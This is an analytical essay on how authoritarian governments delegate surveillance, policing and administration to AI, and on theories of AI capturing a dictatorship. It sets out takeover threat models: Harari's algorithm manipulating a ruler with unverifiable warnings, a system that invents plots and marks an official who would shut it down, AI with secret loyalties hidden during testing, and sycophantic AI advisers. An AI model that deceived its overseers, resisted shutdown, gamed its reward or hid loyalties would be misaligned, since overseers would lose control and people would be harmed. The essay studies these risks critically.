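# Automated government in authoritarian states: what rulers hand to AI and how dependence on it could weaken them

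## What authoritarian governments delegate to AI, and what could go wrong

Authoritarian governments have begun to use AI in surveillance, policing, the courts and everyday administration. In Moscow, for example, the metro's face recognition system, Sfera, was introduced as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 it had helped police detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six government AI systems in countries from the United States to China. Many past protesters also reported arrests shortly before big public holidays, when no new protest had begun.

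Delegating government work to AI is useful to a ruler, but it may also be risky, because whoever can run, alter or switch off the system controls that work. That might be an official, a foreign intelligence service or the supplier, and some writers think it could one day be the AI itself.

A government can delegate as much of a decision to a crude system as to a sophisticated one. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where police watch the Uyghur minority, a policing platform called IJOP gathers data with advanced computer vision. Yet investigators found that simple rules, rather than a trained model's predictions, determined whom the police detained, according to Sania and colleagues.

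The evidence is uneven. Dictatorships publish little about themselves, and some of what they publish is deliberately false, as Geddes, Wright and Frantz point out in *How Dictatorships Work*. Vendors, meanwhile, have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. Research also focuses heavily on China, and Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) write in *Digital Authoritarianism* that the field still needs work beyond "well studied cases such as Russia and China".

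### Authoritarian states and the people a ruler must listen to

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and whose courts, legislature and press are not independent enough to check those rulers. "Dictatorship" and "autocracy" mean roughly the same thing, though scholars' definitions differ slightly. Geddes and colleagues consider only elections, and count a country as a dictatorship if its leaders took power without a reasonably fair and competitive vote, or won such a vote and then changed the rules to limit competition.

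Autocracies now outnumber democracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that scores countries with the help of several thousand experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population living in the autocracies. Some countries are so close to the threshold that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The category is very broad and includes China and North Korea, but also India, where elections still matter a good deal more.

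Authoritarian states differ in how many people the ruler has to listen to. In a one-party state such as China, senior party bodies meet under formal rules, and the leader needs the support of at least some colleagues. A king in a ruling dynasty has to consider his relatives, and a military ruler has to consider other officers, who can threaten to use their own troops. A personal dictator has to listen to hardly anyone. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, calls this kind of ruler an established autocrat, one whose allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel, and gives Stalin after the purges as an example. A country can move between these conditions without changing its constitution. Mao, for example, listened to interests within the system before 1958 but later overrode them.

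The number matters for AI because it is also roughly how many people might notice that a system is misleading the ruler and be able to say so. The historian Yuval Noah Harari starts from this point when he argues that an AI could capture a dictatorship more easily than a democracy.

### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an automated system a part in a decision. The part can be small or large. Imagine an interior ministry that wants to stop certain citizens from travelling abroad, and that could use software for this in any of four ways:

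1. The system advises. An officer who is already considering a ban on a particular person asks for an assessment, reads it and decides.
2. The system flags cases. It searches everyone's records and sends the officer a list of names. The officer decides on each name, but never looks at anyone who is not on the list.
3. The system decides, subject to a human veto. It issues a ban that takes effect after two days unless the officer cancels it.
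4. The system decides and acts alone. The ban goes straight to the border posts, and the traveller learns of it at passport control.

The move from advising to flagging is larger than it looks, because the software now determines whose case is reviewed at all. The veto then reverses the effect of an officer's inaction. An officer who fails to act because they are ill, busy or bored lets people travel under the second arrangement but stops them from travelling under the third.

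Russia has built something close to the fourth. President Vladimir Putin signed the law behind its electronic draft registry in April 2023, and the registry launched nationwide in May 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). When a conscription office posts a summons in the registry, the man summoned is automatically banned from leaving the country until he reports, as Meduza explains in *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). The system is a database with a rule attached and doesn't require AI in any strong sense. One procedure can also sit at two points on the scale, since an office may still choose whom to summon even though the ban is automatic.

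How the ban works at airports is less certain. IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025) relays the account of a 28-year-old man who received a summons on 8 September 2025 and tried to fly out of Sheremetyevo on holiday a few days later. He wrote that officers told him the ban was in their database and they could do nothing about it. The outlet warns that the story may be fake, because the notice in his photograph does not name an enlistment office. In late December the lawyer Artem Klyga said that most people with a summons could still leave without trouble, and a Meduza reader who had received formal notice of further restrictions could still take out loans that those restrictions should have blocked. Enforcement seems to have tightened since. Kohanets' *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* cites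 a Moscow Times report that automatic bans have begun to reach conscripts who did not appear when summoned.

A system can do less than the law provides, but it can also do more when the human check exists mainly on paper. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the shared features of modern surveillance systems. That seems too sweeping, since the comparison of six systems, which Barez co-wrote, describes several with human operators. The problem is that operators may not check enough. Israel's army says that its analysts verify every target recommended by Lavender, a system for identifying militants in Gaza. Investigative reports say that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to confirm that the target was male. Israel counts as a democracy in V-Dem's data, and automation bias, the habit of accepting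 a machine's output without checking it enough, is not peculiar to any form of government. Where that bias is strong, a system that nominally flags or recommends is in effect making the decision.

### What rulers fear, and why automation appeals to them

Dictators are short of honest information because the more people fear a ruler, the less truth they tell. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for it and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, which convinced him that only the Greeks knew how to listen.

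The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu made a worse mistake in December 1989, when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest that he thought was friendly. The crowd jeered him, and he was executed four days later.

Wintrobe drew the conclusion that a more powerful dictator has more to be afraid of. This does not quite follow, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues show in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?* (2024). In their model a ruler does not know whether the public supports the regime. Call the initial probability that it does *p*. A popular ruler always sees public displays of support. An unpopular one sees them too with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people pretend. After a display of support, the probability that the ruler really is popular becomes

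*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose that *p* is 40%. In a mild regime, where *q* is 10%, applause raises the figure to 87%. In a harsh regime, where *q* is 90%, applause raises it only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

But in the model, repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces in advance. A very repressive ruler therefore sends them out whether or not there is a threat, and survives. Moderately repressive rulers are the ones in danger, because they may gamble that the applause is sincere, as Ceaușescu did. Only Wintrobe's point about information still holds, and that is the part that matters for AI. In the basic model, the ruler and the opposition have the same poor information. Surveillance that informed only the ruler would give the ruler an advantage, which is probably much of its appeal. But it may not work, because frightened people behave carefully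 in front of cameras too, and where real opponents are rare, even a fairly accurate system will mostly flag harmless people.

A ruler who knew what the public thought would still be exposed to colleagues and guards. Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32. Political scientists call part of this problem the guardianship dilemma, because any force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. McMahon and Slantchev argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that the dilemma is less strict than it sounds, since officers who seize the state must then defend it themselves, which is unattractive when it faces a serious enemy. But guards can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by refusing to fight off an uprising. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*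 (2022) treats this option as central to the problem. In Romania in 1989, the army used force against the crowds for a while and then refused to continue.

Rulers need reliable information about their own elites as well as the public, as Talgatova notes in *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026), and surveillance can provide both. Automation could also reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler has to worry about, because cameras and software can replace people who might sympathise with a crowd or want the ruler's job, although the technicians who run these systems might do the same.

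### How delegation turns into dependence

A government depends on an automated system when it can no longer do a task, or check how the task is done, without that system. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. In the imaginary ministry, once software issues most of the travel bans, there is little reason to keep paying officers to read files. The experienced officers retire, and their successors never learn to judge cases because they don't handle any. Folders that any colleague could open are replaced by scores and database fields that make sense only inside the system that produced them. After a few years, the ministry no longer employs anyone who could independently review a sample of cases to check whether the bans fall on the right people.

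This last loss is probably the worst because it is the hardest to see. An empty department can be seen in the budget, but a system whose output nobody can judge looks the same from outside as one that works.

In an open society, outsiders can sometimes make up for the loss. Amsterdam's city government built a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud and let outside evaluators examine it. Tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and the city scrapped it after a series of audits. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, and SlimmeCheck is the only one that officials formally dismantled. Public information about oversight was scarcest for the Chinese and Russian systems and for the Israeli army's. Secrecy of this kind is therefore not confined to dictatorships, but dictatorships lack the courts and newspapers that might later force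 disclosure.

Dependence does not always increase across the four degrees of delegation. A ministry may rely completely on software that only flags suspects if no one remembers another way to find them. Software that imposes bans on its own may create little dependence if clerks could take the work back within a week.

Russia's draft registry perhaps falls somewhere in between. It combines each man's addresses, education, job, property, health, police record, taxes, pension records and court history, according to *Electronic military register*, a description by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Conscription offices worked on paper until recently and could presumably do so again, but they could not compile all these records by hand or get them to every border post.

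### Four sources of vulnerability

The most obvious way such a system can hurt the government that uses it is by making mistakes. The imaginary ministry's software can stop a loyal engineer from flying to a trade fair (a false positive) or let a real conspirator board the plane (a false negative). These mistakes weaken a regime without strengthening anyone in particular, unless someone learns when they happen and exploits them.

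Insiders can also misuse the system. An official with the right password might ban a business rival or sell exemptions. The Russian registry appears to make this possible. Meduza describes an investigation into a cyberattack on the registry's developer, which revealed a way to quietly delete particular men's records, cancel their summonses and hide them from the conscription lists. It is unclear whom the military meant to protect, and the tool could have a legitimate use for secret personnel. But if the deletions leave no trace that a superior can see, the ruler cannot tell that use from a corrupt one.

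Dependence on automated systems also gives leverage to outsiders, both intruders who break in and suppliers who can withhold updates, spare parts or service. The anti-war activist Grigory Sverdlin says that hackers have paralysed the Russian draft database for several months. This is one opponent's account, and the practical damage depends on how much the conscription offices had come to rely on the database by then. Such an attack would be only a nuisance if the government still had clerks to do the work, but a crisis if it had let them go.

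The remaining risk is losing control to the AI system itself. In the extreme case, an algorithmic takeover, the system gains effective power over a state by controlling what the ruler knows and which orders reach the people who carry them out. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it cannot feel the loyalty and readiness for sacrifice on which strong states rely. That alone proves little, since ordinary weapons also lack loyalty. The argument also depends on the paper's claim that these systems will develop in ways their owners can neither predict nor punish. This is a forecast about future AI, whereas error, misuse and intrusion can happen even with a simple database.

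## The argument that a dictatorship is easier for an AI to capture

Harari, the author of *Sapiens*, has probably done most to popularise the idea that dictatorships are easier for an AI to capture. He argues for it in chapter 10 of *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, and in the WIRED essay "Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms". In the takeover he describes, algorithms gain control without a robot revolt, and the ruler stays in office in name.

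The argument has five premises:

1. In a dictatorship, power runs through one person. Information flows to a single hub and orders flow out of it, as Harari puts it in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema.
2. That person cannot observe a whole country, and so depends on information that others have filtered.
3. Whoever controls the filter controls the person, and through that person the state.
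4. AI is becoming the filter.
5. Nobody can frighten an AI, so the ruler loses the usual means of keeping a subordinate in line.

If all five hold, an AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating "just a single paranoid individual", as Harari put it to the Romanian news site SpotMedia in *AI is not all good news for dictators*. An AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, big companies and NGOs.

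Harari thinks an AI could easily manipulate an autocrat, because autocrats tend to be paranoid. This seems only partly right, since a paranoid ruler will readily believe that a minister is plotting but may just as readily suspect the AI and the people who built it.

### Tiberius, Sejanus and the call at four in the morning

Harari's main historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who ruled from AD 14 to 37. Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the troops who protected the emperor, and gathered its scattered units into one camp at Rome. In AD 26 Tiberius left the city and soon settled on the island of Capri. The Roman historian Tacitus writes that Sejanus had encouraged the move. Soldiers carried the emperor's letters, so the move would let Sejanus control most of what Tiberius read and who saw him. Over the next few years Sejanus brought down one rival after another,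 including members of the imperial family. Harari concludes that Sejanus had become the real centre of power and Tiberius a puppet.

*Nexus* then sets the problem in 2050. A security algorithm wakes a dictator at four in the morning to tell him that the defence minister is about to have him assassinated, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator objects that the minister is his most loyal supporter. The algorithm replies that it heard what the minister told the assassins. When the dictator asks whether the recordings could be fakes, the algorithm says that it has checked, but that explaining how would take a couple of weeks and the assassins will arrive within the hour.

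If the dictator ignores the warning and it is true, he dies. If he acts on it, the algorithm has removed a powerful minister with only its warning as evidence, and can do the same to anyone else who gets in its way. This works even if the minister is innocent, because the dictator has no other way to check the warning.

### How much runs through one person

The first premise describes a personal dictatorship well and a one-party state less well. Harari described a version for one-party states in a 2020 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. China Heritage's *Viral Alarm* reproduces the transcript. In Harari's story, the Chinese Communist Party lets an algorithm follow its members, about 80 million by his count, and choose who gets the lower-ranking posts in cities and local branches. The Politburo, the small committee at the top, keeps the senior appointments. Soon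 everyone trusts the algorithm's choices, though nobody understands them. By the time the Politburo becomes alarmed, it is too late, because the algorithm has already appointed all the lower-ranking officials.

Stalin did something similar to the algorithm in Harari's story. After becoming the Soviet party's general secretary in 1922, he used the post's control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their careers. But he wanted something from those people and could ask them for it. Officials whom an algorithm promotes owe it nothing in practice unless the algorithm, or someone operating it, can demand something in return. The story is more convincing as an account of how a party could lose the ability to judge its own officials. That dependence would harm the party, but it would not yet be a takeover.

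A larger leadership protects a regime only if its members do not all rely on the same source of information. Suppose each member of a leading committee has a 50% chance of failing to notice that a system is misleading them. If seven members check independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. If all seven read the same briefing and have no other information, they are likely to fail together, and the chance stays close to 50%. A collective leadership is therefore harder to fool than a single ruler as long as its members keep their own contacts in the provinces, the army and the ministries.

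Democracies also give some individuals a great deal of power. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike, and no court or committee has time to review a decision that takes minutes. A false warning during those minutes would be about as dangerous in Washington as in Moscow. Harari's comparison works better for slower decisions, such as a purge of the defence ministry, where judges, journalists and legislators have time to object if they do their jobs. The two kinds of state differ mostly in how long a manipulated leader can carry on before somebody stops him.

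Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, whereas dozens of emperors were "assassinated, overthrown or manipulated" by generals, governors and relatives. Most of the modern dictators in Svolik's figures also fell to insiders. But the murder of an emperor is evidence only that subordinates are dangerous, not that someone can run an empire by deciding what the emperor reads. Successful manipulation of that kind would leave few traces for historians to count.

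### Whether controlling the information is enough

Sejanus controlled much of what Tiberius read, but the emperor still managed to remove him. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent a warning to Capri with a trusted slave, so at least one letter got past the guards. Tiberius then secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro. On 18 October AD 31 Macro brought a long letter from the emperor to the Senate, after telling Sejanus that it would grant him new powers. Macro sent the guardsmen posted outside back to their camp with news of a reward and replaced them with the city's night watch. The letter ended by denouncing Sejanus, who was dead by the end of the day. The biographer Suetonius adds that Tiberius watched from a cliff for prearranged signals, in case the messengers were delayed.

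So the third premise is too simple. Sejanus controlled most of the information that reached Tiberius, but not the orders Tiberius sent out. The guards had obeyed Sejanus because they believed the emperor backed him, and they stopped when they learned otherwise. Someone who filters a ruler's information can steer him for years, but to survive his suspicion they also need power over the people who carry out his orders. An AI that only wrote a dictator's morning briefing would be in much the same position, and the dictator could end its influence by phoning a general. An AI that also relayed orders to the police and operated the drones would be far harder to remove, because the order to remove it would have to pass through it.

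Harari grants in *Nexus* that a skilful dictator can play men like Sejanus and Macro off against each other, but argues that this stops working once a single inscrutable AI gathers and analyses all the information.

But a dictator need not rely on a single AI. Autocrats have long kept several security services so that each can inform on the others, and Syria under the Assad family had four main ones. A ruler could do the same with AI systems. Tang suggested something similar for ordinary people to Harari in 2020. A person with several AI assistants can have them compare notes, and if one consistently acts against that person's interests, the others can warn them.

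How much a dictator gains from checking one AI system against another depends on how different the systems are. Two models trained on the same police files, or two products built on the same underlying model, will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. When the systems disagree, someone has to work out which one is right, and that role gives them power.

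Keeping the systems apart also sacrifices some of the benefit of pooling data. Sheena Chestnut Greitens described a similar trade-off for human agencies in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), where rulers who split up their security services to prevent coups become worse at gathering intelligence on the population. Institutions strong enough to regulate the AI could also limit the dictator, according to the summary of Harari's chapter in SuperSummary's guide to *Nexus*.

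The fourth premise, that AI is becoming the filter, is still mostly a forecast. Moscow's face recognition, Xinjiang's IJOP and Russia's draft registry all sort citizens for officials, but none of them selects what a president reads. AI could start doing so without any ruler choosing it. Officials may begin drafting their reports with AI language models, and the aides who condense those reports may use them too. The ruler would then be reading AI summaries of AI-drafted reports while believing that he relies on people.

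### A subordinate without fear or ambition

Officials obey a dictator partly because he can imprison them, which he cannot do to a program. This difference matters less than it first appears because fear also leads officials to lie to dictators, as Wintrobe argued. An adviser without fear might therefore be an improvement, though a model can still learn to flatter if the people who train it reward agreeable answers.

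Rulers can also control software in ways that Tiberius could not control Sejanus. Engineers can copy a system and ask it the same question a thousand times. They can feed it an invented plot to see what it reports, or go back to last year's version if they dislike this year's. But a dictator cannot do any of this himself. He has to rely on the engineers, who, like any other subordinates, may take bribes or hide bad news.

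A larger gap in the argument is that none of the five premises gives the AI a reason to take over, whereas Sejanus had ambitions. Harari answers that the algorithm need not be conscious to manoeuvre against a minister, and this seems right, because a badly chosen goal could be enough. If a security service rates its system by the number of plots it uncovers, the system might learn to report plots that do not exist, and to list an official who wants to shut it down among the plotters. Testing whether real models behave this way requires experiments on them rather than examples from Roman history.

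A system that raised false alarms would make the ruler's decisions worse without pushing them in any consistent direction, so it would not be governing. To take over, an AI would have to pursue the same ends across many decisions and keep the ruler from noticing.

The other possibility is that someone else controls the AI, such as the security chief who writes its instructions or a foreign intelligence service that has tampered with it. The AI would then need no aims of its own, and much simpler software would be enough. But the dictator would have lost power to a human rival using AI, and dictators faced the danger of human rivals long before AI existed.

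### Rulers and plotters who no longer need people

A rival worry is that AI will obey the people who control it too well. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state. Until now, anyone who wanted to take or hold power by force has needed many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. If AI can do their work, their refusal is no longer a safeguard.

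The report describes three routes. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty that stays hidden during testing and could carry over to later systems if AI helps build its successors. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. The report covers established democracies as well as dictatorships, because the people who run an AI company or a government could take any of these routes in either.

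Openly loyal AI would mostly help a sitting dictator. Romania's army stopped fighting for Ceaușescu in 1989, whereas machines that followed orders would have kept fighting. Harari accepts that AI has such advantages for dictators. He told SpotMedia that the Securitate, Ceaușescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its peak and still could not keep track of everyone all the time. A future dictator could leave most of that work to cameras, phones and AI.

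An AI with secret loyalties, one that covertly serves someone other than the dictator, would be much worse for him. It could gain power over him as Sejanus did over Tiberius, but a person would have planned it, and that person could be a security chief or an engineer whose name the dictator has never heard.

The weak point in this account is that it requires very capable AI. Software can watch a crowd and choose whom to arrest, but a ruler still needs people willing to make the arrests and control the streets until machines can do this too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about more capable systems, so their argument applies less to a regime that has automated its records and surveillance but still relies on human riot police.

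### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which nobody needs to seize power. They argue that states serve human interests largely because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its security forces, so it cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from.

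The paper draws a comparison with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. If AI came to produce most of the wealth and do most of the government's work, other states would become more like rentier states.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to let this happen. Their rivals are adopting AI, it is cheaper and faster than a civil service, and they could expect it to give them more control. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. The process can occur without a plot by the AI, even if each system does exactly what its operators ask.

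At first, crime and petty corruption might fall and services might improve. But citizens would lose the ability to put pressure on the state, because it could predict protests and shut them down early. In the extreme case, the law would become too complex for people to follow without AI, and the state would work for its own survival with little regard for anyone living in it.

The paper says less about what would happen to a dictator, but it suggests that politicians may come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A dictator could come to rely on AI in the same way. He would still sign every decree, but he would have no way to judge the options he was given.

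The oil comparison only partly supports this. Oil revenue made the Saudi royal family less dependent on taxpayers, but the family still rules the country. The example shows a government that came to need its citizens less, which fits *AI-Enabled Coups* at least as well as it fits a general loss of human control. Unlike oil, AI can give advice and draft laws, so it might affect a ruler in ways that oil never did.

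The gradual account also depends on continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while the systems still needed human supervisors, those supervisors would keep some of the leverage that officials have now.

### Where the accounts conflict and what each predicts

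The three accounts disagree mainly about obedience, and they cannot all be true of one system at the same time. Harari's dictator loses power because the AI escapes his control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the danger to everyone else is that the AI does what its master wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose their influence even if every system follows its instructions.

However, one could follow the other. A dictator who replaces his guards with obedient machines also dismisses the people who could have switched the machines off. If a later version is less obedient, he has no one to use against it, as Tiberius used Macro against Sejanus. Plotters who used AI to seize a state would have the same problem, with even fewer people to keep the AI in check.

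Under all three accounts, authoritarian governments will adopt more AI, so adoption figures alone can't show which account is right. If Harari is right, signs of capture should appear first in personal dictatorships where one system informs the leader. Outsiders might see senior figures arrested or dismissed after the system issues warnings about them, with no official able to explain why. Regimes with several competing sources of information should resist capture for longer. No one has yet documented an AI capturing a ruler in this way.

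*AI-Enabled Coups* focuses on the security forces. Its argument suggests that rulers will be most eager to automate the jobs in which a human refusal would most endanger them, such as guarding the palace and putting down protests. As they do so, defections during a crisis should become rarer, and struggles within the elite should increasingly be about who may change the systems' instructions.

On the gradual account, democracies and dictatorships would change in similar ways, with no single moment at which control passes. Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting these changes by measuring AI's share of GDP, the complexity of legislation, and the part AI plays in legal processes, policymaking and security. These measures would be hard to collect in a dictatorship, and would not by themselves show whether the ruler had weakened along with everyone else.

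A better test of the ruler's control is what happens when he disagrees with the system. If he cancels an arrest that it recommended, he is still in charge if the police release the suspect, but not if they go ahead because their orders come from the system. If he never cancels an arrest, outsiders cannot tell whether he agrees with the system's judgement or can no longer check it.

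## Theories of which functions a ruler automates first

How much power a ruler could lose to an automated system depends on which jobs it does. Political economists model dictators as people who want to stay in power and who weigh the drawbacks of each way of doing so. Few of their models include AI, and they don't rank government functions by how soon a ruler would automate them. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* describes a growing awareness that research on digital dictatorship lacks the theory to connect the tools with rulers' strategic aims. The models do explain what a ruler would hope to gain: cheaper monitoring, fewer officials who can betray him, and information that has not passed through frightened subordinates.

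### Cheaper monitoring and what a ruler does with it

A ruler can keep citizens quiet by buying their support or by punishing them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that the choice depends on how well the ruler can tell citizens apart. Large protests need radicals to organise them and moderates to join them. If the police cannot identify the radicals, the ruler spends money on services for everyone, such as clinics, so that the moderates stay at home.

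In a hypothetical town of 50,000 people, 100 are radicals. Keeping the moderates content costs 5 million yuan a year, and locking up a radical costs 20,000. If the police can find only ten radicals, the other 90 will keep organising, and the ruler still has to pay the 5 million. If the police can find all 100, he can jail them for 2 million instead and save 3 million. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare.

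Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance project that began in 1998 and reached different counties at different times. About 40 of some 320 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts then rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in their counties than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties and districts. Political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to other counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was only 0.13. Welfare spending kept growing in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than in the others.

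This is fairly good evidence that surveillance leads to more targeted repression, at least in China. The detention figures come from an incomplete database, but Xu compares changes within each county, so steady under-reporting matters less. The evidence that surveillance saves money on policing is much weaker. Local security budgets rose, even though they excluded the Golden Shield, which the central government mostly paid for. Perhaps the system identified more people for the police to arrest, and officers still had to make the arrests.

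The effect may also wear off. By 2017 pilot counties were detaining no more activists than other counties, possibly because most dissidents were already in prison or because people had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it.

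Xu's theory covers stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income. Of these, poorer and less organised governments may gain most, since they could never have afforded a network of informers like East Germany's. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly predicts that AI will affect politics most where it makes monitoring and content production easier for "lower-capacity actors".

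### Officials who can refuse or take bribes

Svolik (2012) opens *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* with David Hume's observation that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". *Repressive agent defections* (2019) formally models the same problem, that leaders cannot repress alone and their agents may shirk. Machines are attractive to leaders who would otherwise have to win over human agents.

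Human agents can also enrich themselves. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) distinguish two ways security officers do this. They can use political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gets from power, or they can take bribes, which cost the ruler nothing directly. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive if political influence is the officers' only option, because corruption distorts their incentives to prevent threats to him.

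A ruler should therefore want to automate posts where officers can sell favours, even if the bribes cost him no money. But automation may only move the corruption to the people who can edit the records, as the tool for quietly deleting men from Russia's draft registry suggests.

Xu adds that digital surveillance probably lowers the risk of a military takeover, because a ruler who catches opponents early needs troops less. Xu leaves this idea for future research to test.

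### Advisers who gain by lying

Wintrobe argued that fear makes subordinates less truthful, but competence can make them more dangerous. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, model a dictator who is vulnerable with probability *q* but does not know whether he is. He can take precautions, which involve some loss but are certain to save him, or carry on as usual, which involves no loss unless he is vulnerable, in which case it destroys him. To help him decide, he appoints a lieutenant whose competence, *θ*, is the probability that the lieutenant's information is correct. The dictator can choose any level of competence from ½, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1.

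A lieutenant who sees danger can report it and collect a wage *w*. If he says instead that all is well and the dictator falls, the opposition gives him a reward *R*. If he was wrong about the danger and the dictator survives, he suffers a punishment *π*. He lies when

*R* > *w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*).

Suppose that *q* is 20% and the punishment is four times the lieutenant's wage. A lieutenant who is right 60% of the time will lie only for a reward of more than 14 times his wage, because the danger he sees may well be a false alarm. One who is right 90% of the time will lie for a little over three times his wage, so a more accurate lieutenant is cheaper to bribe. Threats of punishment also have limited force, because a dictator must survive to punish a traitor, as Egorov and Sonin pointed out in *Dictators and Their Viziers*.

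Repression makes the problem worse. A dictator who has executed his rivals can expect the same if he falls, so he chooses a less able but more loyal lieutenant. He then gets worse advice, including on matters where nobody has a reason to lie. The model shows how a rational ruler could surround himself with people who know too little to warn him, though it cannot establish why Putin invaded Ukraine.

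Among rulers who repress their rivals, more effective repression leads to even less competent advisers, a less prominent result in the paper but one that matters more for automation. Power is worth more when few challengers appear, so the ruler has more to lose from a betrayal. Egorov and Sonin do not discuss AI in this paper, and by repression they mean eliminating defeated rivals, whereas Xu counts detained activists. If the result carries over, though, a ruler who adopts AI surveillance could know more about his citizens but get worse advice on other matters.

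A ruler who replaces a competent adviser with software can still be betrayed by the people who run it. The program itself has no motive to betray him, since the opposition cannot reward it and *R* would be zero, but the opposition can reward its operators. Egorov and Sonin write that relying on someone's private information is "effectively, sharing power" with that person. In their handbook chapter *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), they apply the point to secret services and name digital surveillance as another source of information. If the secret service operates the surveillance, the ruler is still sharing power with the same people.

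An AI adviser might also tell a ruler what he wants to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that aims partly at accuracy and partly at making the user feel well served, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe. A user who knows this can correct for the tilt but still learns less, because the answers depend less on the facts. Better-informed users get better advice, so a dictator whose ministers already tell him little would get worse advice. The model concerns individuals seeking political advice, so applying it to rulers is speculative.

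The rulers with the most reason to replace an adviser with software may also be poor judges of that software. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the adviser can seize power. A ruler like Uganda's Idi Amin, too incompetent to count on winning such a contest, does best with no right-hand man. Software might look ideal to such a ruler, but he would probably struggle to notice when it was wrong.

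### Four criteria and a predicted order

These theories and the technical requirements of software suggest four conditions for early automation. The function should already produce plenty of data, and it should soon become clear whether each output was right. Mistakes should harm people who cannot retaliate. A traveller whom the police wrongly stop can do little to the ruler, while a general whom he wrongly dismisses may have allies who command troops. The people who now do the work should be expensive, or the ruler should distrust them.

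| Function | Data | Feedback | Who suffers from mistakes | Current staff | Predicted timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matching | Plentiful: ID photos and numbers | Quick: an officer can check papers | Mostly ordinary people | Costly at scale | Early |
| Censorship | Plentiful: posts and past deletions | Fairly quick: reviewers can check samples | Mostly ordinary users | Costly at scale | Early |
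| Police alerts | Plentiful: tickets, hotels, phones | Quick for fixed rules, poor for predicted intentions | Petitioners, activists, minorities | Costly, sometimes corrupt | Early for fixed rules, later for predictions |
| Licences and benefits | Good, if records are digital | Uneven: wrongly refused applicants complain, wrongly approved ones don't | Mostly the poor and small businesses | Numerous, sometimes corrupt | Middle |
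| Sentencing | Good: past judgments | Quick on consistency, poor on justice | Mostly defendants without connections | Judges with local ties | Middle, mainly as advice |
| Budget allocation | Officials may distort it | Slow: often years | Ministries and provinces as well as the public | Self-interested | Late |
| Promotion of officials | Officials may distort it | Slow | Members of the elite | Patrons who favour their own clients | Late |
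| Command of force | Scarce for coups and uprisings | Possibly too late to help | Possibly the ruler himself | The most dangerous if disloyal | Last on three criteria, first on distrust |

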